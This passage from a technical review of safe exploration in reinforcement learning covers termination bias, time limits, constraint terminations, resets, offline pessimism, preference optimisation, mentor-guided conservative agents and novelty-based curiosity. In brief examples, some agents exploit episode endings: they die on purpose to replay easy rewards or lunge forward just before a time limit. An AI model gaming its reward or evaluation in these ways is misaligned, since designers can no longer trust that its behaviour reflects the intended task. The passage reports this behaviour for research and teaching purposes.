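A mentor may not be available, so Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the agent do nothing. In each round it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations get further from that one. Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent that always follows the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extreme situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero.

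Their algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation at a distance of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this is about 14. Outside the boundary, the agent always abstains. Inside, it divides the space into small regions and acts in each one until it has evidence that acting there is harmful. The agent is therefore optimistic inside the boundary, where the harm from a mistake is limited, and pessimistic outside it. For situations drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero.

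Distance here serves as a hazard prior, which protects the agent only if harm increases gradually with distance. A deadly door right beside the safe path would violate that assumption. Liaw and Plaut also note that their model has no true traps, because an agent with enough rounds left can make up for any single loss.

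## Do episode endings and resets act as hidden caution?

Most video games have no permanent traps, because a new game starts after every death. Curious agents still tend to learn to stay alive in them, even with no reward for points and no penalty for dying. Whether novelty-seeking produces this caution by itself depends largely on what the training program does with the return when the game ends.

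### The price of "game over"

Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate towards a target that normally includes the estimated value of the next state, a practice known as bootstrapping. At game over, most programs leave that part out:

target = r + γV(s′) if the episode continues

target = r if the episode ends

This treats death as an absorbing state with no further reward, even if the next game starts a moment later.

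Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 on every step and γ = 0.99, so playing for ever is worth 100. On one step it can get an extra 5 at a 10 per cent risk of ending the game. The gamble is worth 6 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 100 = 95.1, so the agent declines it. There is no explicit penalty for dying, but the agent would lose all future reward. If the return carried on into an equally good new game, the gamble would be worth 6 + 99 = 105 and the agent would take it.

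Designers use a reward of −1 per step to make agents hurry. With this reward, playing forever gives a return of −100, while dying at once gives −1. Even an extra penalty of 50 for dying would not deter the agent, because −51 is still better than −100. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trains a controller to keep an exoskeleton upright, warns that unless rewards are always positive, the agent "tends to kill itself on purpose".

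Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an ideal agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and an alternative has positive value, and seeks certain death if rewards are always negative. Adding the same constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can reverse the agent's behaviour because the value of death stays at 0 while all other values shift.

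The effect can be mistaken for a learned skill. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, they replaced the learned reward with the same positive number for every action and gave the agent no demonstrations. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. The same bias does harm when the agent should finish quickly, because it can collect more reward by going in circles.

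### When death is only boring

Novelty bonuses are normally zero or positive, so cutting off the return at death gives any curious agent a reason to survive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, with no reward except the error in predicting what their actions would lead to. To study curiosity without the added incentive to survive, they also removed the end-of-episode signal, so the value estimate carried on from the last moment of one game into the first of the next.

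An agent that dies then loses only the difference in future novelty between its current position and the start of a new game. Death is therefore, in the study's words, "to be avoided only if it is boring". If the agent expects bonuses worth 30 from its current position and 22 from the start, it loses about 8 by dying instead of 30. If it expected larger bonuses from the start, it would gain by dying.

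The agents mostly avoided dying. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and the remaining bricks form increasingly complicated patterns. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and can predict well. The agent therefore stays alive to see something new, and scores points as it does. Curious agents beat random play in 70 to 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on how the program encoded the images, but did worse in a few, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

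### Two returns, two endings

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues compared the two ways of computing the return by training agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the novelty bonus. Some agents had an episodic intrinsic return, which stops at game over, and others had a non-episodic one, which continues. The non-episodic agents found more rooms, and one run found 21 of the first level's 24. (The term "episodic bonus" has a different meaning in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023), where it refers to novelty relative to the current episode.)

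Burda and colleagues explain the advantage with the example of Alice, a player trying a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably get a game over, but success would satisfy her curiosity. If a game over cut her future return to zero, she might be too risk-averse to try. In fact, she loses the time it takes to replay the familiar early part of the game.

The same argument doesn't work for points. If the extrinsic return also continued after game over, an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this for ever. RND therefore learns two value estimates, or value heads, and adds them together:

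V = V_E + V_I

V_E estimates future game reward and stops at game over. V_I estimates future novelty and continues into the next game. Suppose V_E is 40, V_I is 30, and a new game offers novelty worth 22. By dying, the program then loses about 48, all 40 in expected reward and 8 in novelty. With a single estimate, it would have to cut off both reward and novelty at game over, or neither.

When Burda and colleagues added the game reward, agents with non-episodic curiosity still found more rooms than agents with episodic curiosity, but the margin was smaller and average scores were similar. When both the curiosity and game returns stopped at game over, agents with a separate value head for each return did slightly worse than agents with one head for both. Separate heads let each return have its own ending and discount factor, but neither head explicitly represents danger.

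This may also help explain why the agents began "dancing with skulls" only after they had run out of easy game rewards. By then V_E was presumably low, so they would have lost few expected points by dying, and their curiosity rewards continued after death anyway.

### Time limits mistaken for deaths

Training programs also stop episodes when time runs out, and many treat this as a death. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent that can't tell how much time is left then gets conflicting learning targets for the same state. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step and continuing from a state is worth 100. The target for that state is 100 on most visits but 1 when time runs out there, so the estimate settles somewhere in between. The problem grows as the agent gets better at surviving, because it reaches the time limit more often.

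If the limit exists only to give the agent varied experience, the remedy is to bootstrap from the last state as if the episode had continued. With this change, Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent on 200-step episodes, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements on simulated walking tasks, and noted that researchers often don't document this choice.

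An episode ending can hide danger as well as add caution. If the task itself ends at the time limit, the agent needs to know how much time is left, and it can then become reckless at the end. In one of Pardo and colleagues' examples, the agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and −1 on every later step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and jump. Hopper agents that were given the remaining time learned to throw themselves forward just before it ran out, gaining distance because the episode ended before the fall could reduce their reward.

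### Ending the return as a safety rule

Some designers use termination deliberately. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode whenever the agent breaks a constraint, on the grounds that an ideal policy never needs to know what to do afterwards. This can be too strict for complex robots. In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 constraint terms, such as limits on joint torque. When any violation cut off all later reward, the robot scored 0. An untrained robot breaks some limit almost whatever it does, so it has little chance to learn how to recover.

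CaT instead gives each violation a probability δ of ending the return, in proportion to its severity:

δ = largest over all constraints of p × (violation / largest recent violation)

In CaT, the termination probability for each constraint is p multiplied by a fraction that can't exceed 1, so p is the maximum probability. For knee and body collisions p is 1, and for most other limits it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. If the rewards from this step onwards are worth 100 and the termination probability δ is 0.25, the violation reduces that value by 25. This changes only the learning calculation, and the simulated robot keeps walking. In simulation, CaT earned a reward of 682.9 and exceeded torque limits 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 593.2 and 8 per cent for a rival constrained method. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of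 Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) applies the technique to spacecraft.

The method relies on positive rewards, for the reason in the first example. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) state this dependence exactly in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, adding a constant κ to every reward adds κ times the probability of survival to the (suitably scaled) objective, so κ controls how cautious the agent is. They stress that this gives no hard guarantee about any single action. The method is also a danger term applied through the episode's ending, because the designer must specify in advance what counts as a violation, and it doesn't protect against hazards that nobody has listed.

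### Learning without resets

An episode ending usually cuts off the return and moves the agent somewhere else. The move alone need not make the agent cautious. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, found that random resets sped up learning in a windy-cliff task but did not change the best policy, whereas a different discount factor did.

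However, a reset affects what the agent gets to practise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, trained simulated robots to steer around obstacles. Every collision still cut off the return, but after the first one the robot stayed where it was and tried again, and only the second triggered a reset. Compared with immediate resets, this raised the final success rate from 93 to 96 per cent in the training environment and from 74 to 80 per cent in an unfamiliar one. An immediate reset takes the robot away from the difficult spots where it most needs practice.

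*ReBound* (Honda, Kada and Hosogaya, 2026) changes the return itself. Its small racing car recovers from a crash on its own within seconds, so treating a crash as the end of the episode adds what Honda and colleagues call a "hidden collision penalty". In their simulation, recovery took 38 steps on average. With γ = 0.99, that delay reduces the value of later driving by 1 − 0.99³⁸, or about 32 per cent, whereas cutting off the return removes all of it. They compared three treatments on a simulated track, scoring each test run only up to its first crash.

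| How training treats a crash | Later value lost | Average return | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the end of the task | All | 52.9 | 70% |
| As an instant recovery | None | 11.1 | 100% |
| As a delay of the actual length (ReBound) | About a third | 139.7 | 3% |

Ignoring the delay made the car reckless, as expected, but the largest penalty didn't produce the safest driving. Honda and colleagues found that the value under this penalty drops so sharply just before a crash that the network can't represent it accurately. ReBound also subtracts a running average from the rewards, which confounds the comparison. Without that step, the car trained on the corrected return earned only 47.4 and crashed in half the runs.

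All this assumes that the car can recover. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested agents that get no resets in environments where some mistakes are permanent. If each step carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of such a mistake, the chance of making one is about 18 per cent over a 200-step episode but more than 99.99 per cent over 10,000 steps without a reset. In one task, a simulated robot arm pushes an object across a table and can't reach it if it falls off. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10 to 95 per cent. When a shelf was added below the edge to catch the object, that share fell to zero, although objects went over the edge just as often. The share also stayed at zero for agents trained with resets.

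Shaik and Venkataraman then added a shield that estimates whether the agent can still get back and takes over if the estimate is too low. In a simple navigation task, it cut the share of trapped runs from 63 per cent to zero when the trap was small, but only from 93 to 91 per cent when it was largest. In the tabletop task, even a shield with perfect knowledge of the traps failed, because the arm couldn't get in front of the sliding object. The learned shield also needed a simulator to label the trap states, and a real robot has no such labels.

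### What a surviving agent has learned

Suppose the trap behind the door only sends the agent back to the start, which takes one step. This is the reversible case, so the agent should enter whenever q is below 10/11. At q = 0.7, the door is worth 20 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.7 = 12.3, against 10 for the path. If the training program treats the return to the start as the end of the episode, a failed attempt is worth 0 instead of 9. The door's value drops to 6, the cutoff returns to 1/2, and the agent stays out. Its beliefs and rewards are the same in both cases, so its caution comes entirely from where the program ends the episode.

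An agent that survives in a game has learned a real skill, predicting and avoiding whatever ends the game. But almost any positive reward would have taught it to survive if its return stops at death. If its return continues after death, its survival shows that starting again is duller than carrying on. One could test this by making every restart lead somewhere new, which should remove much of the agent's reason to stay alive if the Breakout explanation is right.

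Either way, the agent learned from many deaths. Most of the RND experiments ran for nearly two billion frames, with a new game starting after every game over. Survival at the end of such training doesn't show that curiosity would protect an agent the first time it met a real trap.

An agent with only one life may even grow more confident as it takes risks. Martin and colleagues proved that an ideal Bayesian agent that keeps surviving risky steps comes to believe that its environment is safe. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to a 1 per cent risk of death at each step and to no risk at all. If it survives, the probability it gives to the dangerous possibility falls to 27 per cent after 100 steps and 0.7 per cent after 500. Each update is correct, but only the agent's death could reverse the trend, and the agent can't learn from that.

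## How can an agent assume that the unknown is bad, and what does that cost?

An agent can avoid the unknown because its value estimates start too low, even if it has no belief about traps. Suppose a greedy agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both the safe path and the door, and happens to take the path first. The path's estimate rises towards 10 while the door's stays at 0, so the agent never opens the door, whatever is behind it. The self-censoring mice in Shen and Dayan's model get stuck in a similar way.

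### Pessimism by accident

Designers often build in this pessimism by accident. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) points out that a new neural network usually gives outputs near 0. If a task has no negative rewards, 0 is the lowest possible return, so the agent's estimates all start near the minimum.

Their example has one state and two actions, which give rewards of 0.1 and 1. A greedy agent repeats whichever action it happens to try first, so whether it gets 0.1 or 1 depends on chance. Adding an exploration bonus to the reward makes this worse because the agent receives the bonus only for the action it takes, which raises that action's estimate even further above the untried one's.

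Raising the network's initial outputs is not a reliable remedy. In a table, an entry stays the same until the agent tries that action, but training a network on one situation also changes its outputs for others. Rashid and colleagues started ten networks with high outputs and trained them all on the same few points. Away from those points, the networks ended up with very different outputs, many of them no longer high. The remedy they propose keeps the optimism outside the network:

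Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

N is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state, C sets the initial optimism, and M sets how quickly it fades. In the two-action example, suppose C = 2, M = 2, and each estimate jumps straight to the observed reward. After one try, the poor action scores 0.1 + 2/4 = 0.6, while the untried action scores 2, so the agent tries the second action next. That action's score drops to 1.5 but never falls below 1, which is still above 0.6, so the agent stays with it.

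The agent chooses its actions using Q⁺, which makes it try new actions wherever it is. It also uses Q⁺ in its bootstrapped targets, which makes it return to states where it has left actions untried. In a maze with a reward only at the goal, this agent found the goal, while agents with count or RND bonuses in their rewards did not. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reliably explored 12 rooms in a quarter of the usual training time, well ahead of the other methods.

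### Learning from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism is deliberate. The agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as medical records or logs of human driving, and can't try anything during training. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this reverses the usual argument for optimism. Optimism normally leads the agent to collect data that corrects its mistakes. If the agent can't collect data, optimism just leads it to choose actions that the dataset barely covers.

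Even an agent that takes the averages in its data at face value has this problem. Suppose the data contain 100 tries of action A, whose true average reward is 0.5, and one try each of ten other actions, whose true average is 0. If single rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the ten looks better than A. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and the highest estimates tend to have the largest errors.

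A lower confidence bound corrects for this by subtracting a penalty that shrinks with the number of tries n:

score = average reward so far − β/√n

This is Strehl and Littman's count bonus, subtracted instead of added. With β = 3, the penalty is 0.3 for A and 3 for each of the others, and the chance that one of them beats A falls below 1 per cent.

Jin and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and computes

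Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Γ(s, a),

where R̂ and T̂ are estimates from the data, as before, and Γ is a penalty that must be at least as large as the likely error in the rest of the expression.

Suppose there is only one state, and every action's true average lies within its penalty of its observed average. The chosen action is then worth at least its score, which is at least as high as the best action's score because the agent picks the highest. The best action's score is at most 2b below its true average, where b is that action's penalty, so the agent loses at most 2b compared with the best action. If the data contain 10,000 tries of the best action and β = 3, the loss is at most 0.06, even if the data hardly cover the other actions.

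In problems with many steps, the loss is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. The data therefore need to cover only what the best policy does. For problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case.

### When the optimist would have been right

This result does not show that pessimism beats the alternatives. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared a whole family of rules for choosing one arm of a bandit from fixed data. Each rule picks the arm with the highest value of

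average reward + α/√n.

A negative α gives a lower-confidence-bound rule, α = 0 gives the greedy rule, and a positive α gives an upper-confidence-bound rule. Xiao and colleagues proved that, within a suitable range of α, all these rules have the same worst-case guarantee, which no method can improve on by more than a logarithmic factor. The worst case depends on the arm with the least data, which a pessimist misses if it is the best arm and an optimist picks if it is bad.

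They also proved that every rule has problems where it loses far more than another rule with an equally good worst case, and that the ratio between the two losses can grow without limit as the amount of data grows.

Whether the pessimistic or the optimistic rule does better depends on which arms the data collectors chose. If they mostly chose good arms, the pessimistic rule picks one of those, while the optimistic rule picks a bad arm that they neglected. If they chose only bad arms, the optimistic rule does better. This second case is rarer when there are many arms. Suppose the data cover five of ten arms well, and those five were picked at random. The optimistic rule's guarantee can be as good as the pessimistic rule's only if they are the five worst arms, which has a probability of 1 in 252. With two arms and data on one of them, the probability is 1 in 2. In simulations with many arms,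 the pessimistic rule did best on nearly all problems.

Xiao and colleagues defend pessimism by judging each rule relative to how hard it is to predict the best arm's value from the data. By this standard, the lower confidence bound is close to optimal and the other two rules are not. But the standard favours a rule that does well when the data cover the best arm, so only people who expect their data to cover it will find the defence convincing.

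Suppose the data come from people who always took the path and never the door. A pessimist assumes the door is worth 0 and stays out, while R-MAX assumes it is worth 20 and enters. If the chance of a trap is 1 per cent, the door is worth 19.8 on average, so the pessimist gives up 9.8. If the chance is 99 per cent, the door is worth 0.2 on average, so R-MAX gives up 9.8. The data would be the same in both cases. A hazard prior could distinguish them, but neither rule uses one.

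### Subtracting the novelty bonus

Counts are of little use when the data consist of images or continuous movements, so offline agents need another measure of unfamiliarity. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) proposes subtracting the novelty bonus that exploring agents add to the reward.

The obvious place to subtract it is from the reward, but this has almost no effect. The agent trains only on actions in the dataset, which are familiar, so their bonus is close to 0. Unfamiliar actions enter the calculation through the bootstrapped target, where the agent looks for the best action in the next state. If the network overrates an action that nobody took there, the error passes into the estimates for earlier states. The penalty therefore belongs inside the target:

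target = r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′)]

Suppose that r = 1 and γ = 0.99, and that the next state offers a familiar action worth 10 and an unfamiliar one with a mistaken estimate of 50. The novelty bonus b is 0 for the familiar action and 45 for the unfamiliar one. Subtracting the bonus from the reward gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, because the action that earned r was familiar and its bonus is 0. Subtracting the bonus from the next action's value instead lowers the unfamiliar action to 5, so the agent uses the familiar one and the target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The two methods would lead to the same policy if the agent could compute exact values for every state and action, but they differ because it has to learn from the actions in the data.

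Rezaeifar and colleagues found that RND didn't separate the dataset's actions from others well enough to serve as the bonus, so they used the error of a network that learns to reconstruct the data instead. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* but found that RND recognised unfamiliar actions about as well as a group of 25 value networks did. They suspect that the predictor network in the earlier test was too small, but could not confirm it.

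Simply adding RND to an offline agent still gave poor results. Nikulin and colleagues traced this to how the agent's policy learns, by adjusting its actions in small steps that lower the penalty. When RND's target network received the state and action as one long list of numbers, these steps did not lead the policy to low-penalty actions. In a small test problem, the steps went in the right direction only close to the familiar actions. Using the state to rescale and shift the network's internal features solved this, and the steps then led to the right action from any starting point.

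The resulting agent averaged 85.2 on 18 datasets from simulated walking robots, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The same learning algorithm without the penalty averaged 16.2, and CQL, a widely used pessimistic method, averaged 73.6. Another method matched the 85.2 but needed up to 50 value networks. On maze tasks, the new agent scored 76.6, compared with 50.6 for CQL and 0 without a penalty.

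The novelty measure that drew agents to the deadly skulls in Montezuma's Revenge can also keep them close to what they know, but it does not distinguish harmless novelty from danger.

### One sign in preference training

The same change of sign appears in training language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, researchers fit a reward function to their choices, and the model learns to give answers that score highly. Many reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well but can give different scores to answers nobody has compared. A confidence bound would require estimating this uncertainty, which is very hard for a large network.

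Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid estimating it. For each candidate reward function r, let J*(r) be the highest value that a model could achieve if r were correct, after a charge for moving away from the original model. The method chooses the r that minimises

misfit(r) − α J*(r) when new comparisons can be collected, or

misfit(r) + α J*(r) when the comparisons are fixed.

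The misfit measures how badly r explains people's choices. Suppose one reward function has a misfit of 10 and a best achievable value of 3, while another has a misfit of 10.1 and a value of 5. With α = 0.1, the optimistic version scores them 9.7 and 9.6 and picks the second. The pessimistic version scores them 10.3 and 10.6 and picks the first. If the misfits differed by more than 0.2, both versions would pick the reward function with the smaller misfit.

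Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a question changes J* but not the predicted choices. The method could therefore raise or lower J* without limit and fit the data equally well. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the average reward of a fixed reference set of answers to be 0. In the final training rule, the optimistic version pushes the model away from these reference answers, and the pessimistic version pulls it towards them.

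For rewards that are linear in known features, Cen and colleagues proved guarantees of the same order as those for standard optimistic and pessimistic methods. In simulated bandits, the optimistic version did slightly worse than plain fitting for the first 100 rounds but better in the long run, as expected of a method that explores. The pessimistic version did better than plain fitting at every dataset size. It also performed consistently well on science questions with three language models, and avoided the over-optimisation that comes from relying too much on the fitted reward.

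### From a pessimistic start to optimistic practice

Many agents train on fixed data and then continue learning in the live task, so neither penalising nor rewarding uncertainty is right throughout. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the change from offline to online learning. Offline methods commonly maximise r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the predicted reward, u is its uncertainty, and λ is the degree of pessimism, which is fixed before the agent has seen the live task.

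The study trained policies with different balances of pessimism and optimism on the same data. After further practice, the most pessimistic policy did best when the live task matched the data, and the most optimistic did best when the task had different physics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four combinations of task and data quality.

The proposed method, HiP3, therefore keeps predicted reward and uncertainty as separate objectives and trains a pool of policies that balance them differently. Trial runs narrow the pool, and a bandit algorithm then chooses a policy at every step of the live task, based on the current state. HiP3 averaged 88.6 on familiar tasks and 77.3 on changed ones, while the best of the other methods in the main comparison averaged 71.9 and 59.4. The agent kept switching between policies, and the policy it used most acted on only 42 per cent of the steps on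 average.

HiP3's performance still drops at the start of live practice. The bandit algorithm is a form of upper confidence bound, so the agent uses an optimistic rule to decide how cautious to be. In these simulations, an agent that chooses badly loses some reward but can choose again. With a real trap, one bold choice could leave it unable to choose again.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

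Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for settings with traps and no restarts. The agent has a set of world-models, each with a probability that it updates by Bayes' rule. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models.

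There are two models of the door, one with a trap and one without. With β = 0.95, the agent considers both as soon as the probability of a trap, q, reaches 5 per cent. The door's worst-case value is then 0, so the agent stays on the path, whereas an agent that maximises expected return would enter at any q below 1/2. Unlike in the original calculation, a larger reward behind the door does not change the agent's choice, because the worst case is still 0.

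Such an agent would rarely learn anything new by itself, so it has a mentor. At each step it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world. It hands over to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0. Suppose that q = 0.06, the path is worth 0.5, a good door is worth 1, and the agent is sure that the mentor would enter. The agent samples the good world 94 per cent of the time, and in that world the mentor would do better by 0.5. If the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, it is below 0.5 a quarter of the time, so the agent hands over with a probability of about 24 per cent.

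Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one gives twice the reward, the agent comes to favour that action.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event that is simple enough for the agent's models to represent, one model matches the true world until the event occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. No evidence gathered before the event can lower this false model's probability relative to the true model's, because both predict the same observations. If β is high enough, the false model stays in the set, and causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe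 the event in advance or even know that it would be bad. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent relies on similar imagined hells, but gives them a large negative reward instead of planning for the worst case.

The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world-model and c is the initial probability of the false model divided by w. If both are 0.01, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β = 0.999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because it gives the agent time to learn which model is true. With w = 0.5, β = 0.99995 would be enough.

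The agent is an ideal that no computer could run in general, and the performance results don't establish how long it takes to match the mentor. The guarantee covers welcome events as well as disasters. With β = 0.999999, a one-in-a-million chance of a trap is enough to keep the agent from opening the door by itself, even though entering would almost certainly double its reward.

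## Does rewarding only moderate novelty keep an agent out of danger?

Adding an exploration bonus draws an agent towards everything new, while subtracting it keeps the agent away. A designer can instead give the highest reward for moderate novelty, which should make the agent move on from what it knows well but hold back from anything very strange.

### The Wundt curve

In the 1870s, the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt proposed that many kinds of stimulation are pleasant at medium intensity and unpleasant when too strong. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) describes how the psychologist Daniel Berlyne built a theory of curiosity on this idea. In his theory, too little stimulation causes boredom, too much causes anxiety, and a moderate amount causes curiosity. Pleasure plotted against stimulation therefore forms an inverted U, called the Wundt curve.

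Berlyne thought stimulation could come from novelty, complexity or uncertainty as well as intensity, which weakens the link between strong stimulation and harm. A very loud noise or a very hot bath can injure an animal, so disliking extreme intensity gives it some direct protection, but something very novel may be harmless.

To use the curve in a program, a designer needs a hedonic function, which turns a measure of novelty into a reward. A common choice subtracts one S-shaped curve from another:

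H(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(n − 0.3))) − w/(1 + e^(−10(n − 0.7)))

Here n is novelty on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term is the reward for novelty, which reaches half its full size at n = 0.3. The second term is an aversion with weight w, which reaches half its full size at n = 0.7. The 10 sets how steep both curves are. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) similarly explains the inverted U as the combined effect of a reward system and an anxiety-aversion system.

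| Novelty | Reward term | Aversion term (w = 1) | Total with w = 1 | Total with w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.32 |

With equal weights, the total never falls below zero, because the aversion term is the same curve shifted to the right and so is always smaller. A very strange object earns the agent almost no reward, but also no penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. When the aversion term's weight, w, is 1.5, the total is negative whenever novelty is above about 0.77. Whether the agent avoids strange things or merely ignores them therefore depends on the weight the designer chooses.

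### What the first curious agents did

In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), Saunders and Gero gave a preference for novelty to a group of agents that judged artworks. The agents shared pictures they found interesting and rewarded each other for finding them. Saunders and Gero varied how much novelty the agents looked for and examined how this affected the art and the group's social organisation. The agents were never in danger, since the worst they could encounter was an uninteresting picture.

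*Modeling Motivation for Adaptive Nonplayer Characters in Dynamic Computer Game Worlds* (Merrick, 2008) uses a version of Saunders's model, which Merrick adapted with Maher, for the computer-controlled characters in an online game. An event is a change between one observation and the next. Its novelty falls each time the event recurs, then recovers while the event is absent. A Wundt curve with equal weights converts this novelty into the agent's only reward. Merrick writes that the low interest in very novel events "can be thought of as caution in unfamiliar situations".

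However, caution was not the main purpose of the design. *Achieving Creative Behavior Using Curious Learning Agents*, which describes the same combination of novelty and Wundt curve, says that curiosity should keep the learner's attention on an interesting goal long enough for it to learn a policy.

The design worked well for that purpose. Merrick's agents lived in a simulated village with a mine, a smithy, a forest and a carpenter's shop, which offered 53 tasks. In 50,000 steps, the curious agents learned about 20 of them. A comparison agent, rewarded for one arbitrarily chosen task at a time, learned about five. Two characters with the same program also developed different trades. One mostly mined iron and forged weapons, and the other mostly cut timber and made furniture.

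In a second experiment, monsters appeared after 50,000 steps and broke the forge and the lathe. The curious agents learned between 7 and 12 new behaviours, such as running towards a monster, killing it or running away from it. The monsters damaged equipment but not the characters, so the experiment didn't test safety. Still, it shows that we should expect an agent with such a reward to value approaching a monster and fleeing from it according to how novel each is.

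The caution in this model also wears off quickly. With Merrick's settings, a completely new event has an interest of about 0.007, and interest peaks at 0.99 when novelty has fallen to one half. If novelty starts at 1 and falls at the faster of the two rates in the experiment, it reaches one half after two or three encounters. An agent that sees a dangerous animal a few times from a safe distance would therefore become much more interested in it, without learning anything about whether it is safe to approach. The RND agents that danced with skulls might have behaved much the same with this curve, since the skull's novelty would have passed through the most rewarding range as they got used to it.

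### Learning progress

An agent can also come to prefer the middle without a designer choosing any thresholds. Schmidhuber, and later Oudeyer and Kaplan, proposed rewarding the agent for learning progress, which is the improvement in its predictions:

reward = earlier prediction error − current prediction error

A familiar activity gives no reward because the prediction error is already low and can't fall much further. Pure noise gives none either, because the error stays high. The agent gets the most reward from activities it is still learning to predict.

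*Leveling up fun* (Brändle, Wu and Schulz, 2025) simulated this with machines that produce random numbers around an average the learner doesn't know. The learner starts with a guess of 50 and a variance of 10, which represents its uncertainty about the guess. After each number, it updates its estimate of the average using Bayes' rule, and the size of the change counts as its learning progress. The table shows the typical size of the first three changes for three machines, calculated from these settings.

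| Variance of the machine's numbers | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 1.29 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The steady machine teaches the learner almost everything with its first number. The wildest machine's numbers vary so much that each one tells the learner very little. If the learner leaves once its moves fall below 0.5, the threshold in the simulation, the middle machine typically holds its interest for five numbers, the steady one for one, and the wild one for none. (The actual simulation required at least three guesses on each machine.)

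Brändle and colleagues then let 98 people play this guessing game without paying them for good guesses. The players made the most guesses with machines of variance 1 and fewer with less or more variable ones. They also stayed longer when a machine was about as variable as they had come to expect. The researchers also analysed ratings of more than 260,000 levels from three video games and found that players of all three preferred levels of intermediate difficulty. The result for the puzzle game is weak evidence, because players rated the difficulty themselves and may have called the levels they enjoyed "intermediate". In Super Mario Maker, where difficulty was the share of players who failed to finish a level, players also liked very easy levels.

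Success is one possible reason for this. In another experiment, 44 people uncovered hidden numbers on grids, and they kept going longer on grids with high numbers even though the points were worth nothing, so learning progress was not the only thing that held their interest. Players who failed a level in these games lost only time, so the results are weak evidence of how people treat novelty when it might be dangerous.

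### Surprises too large to learn from

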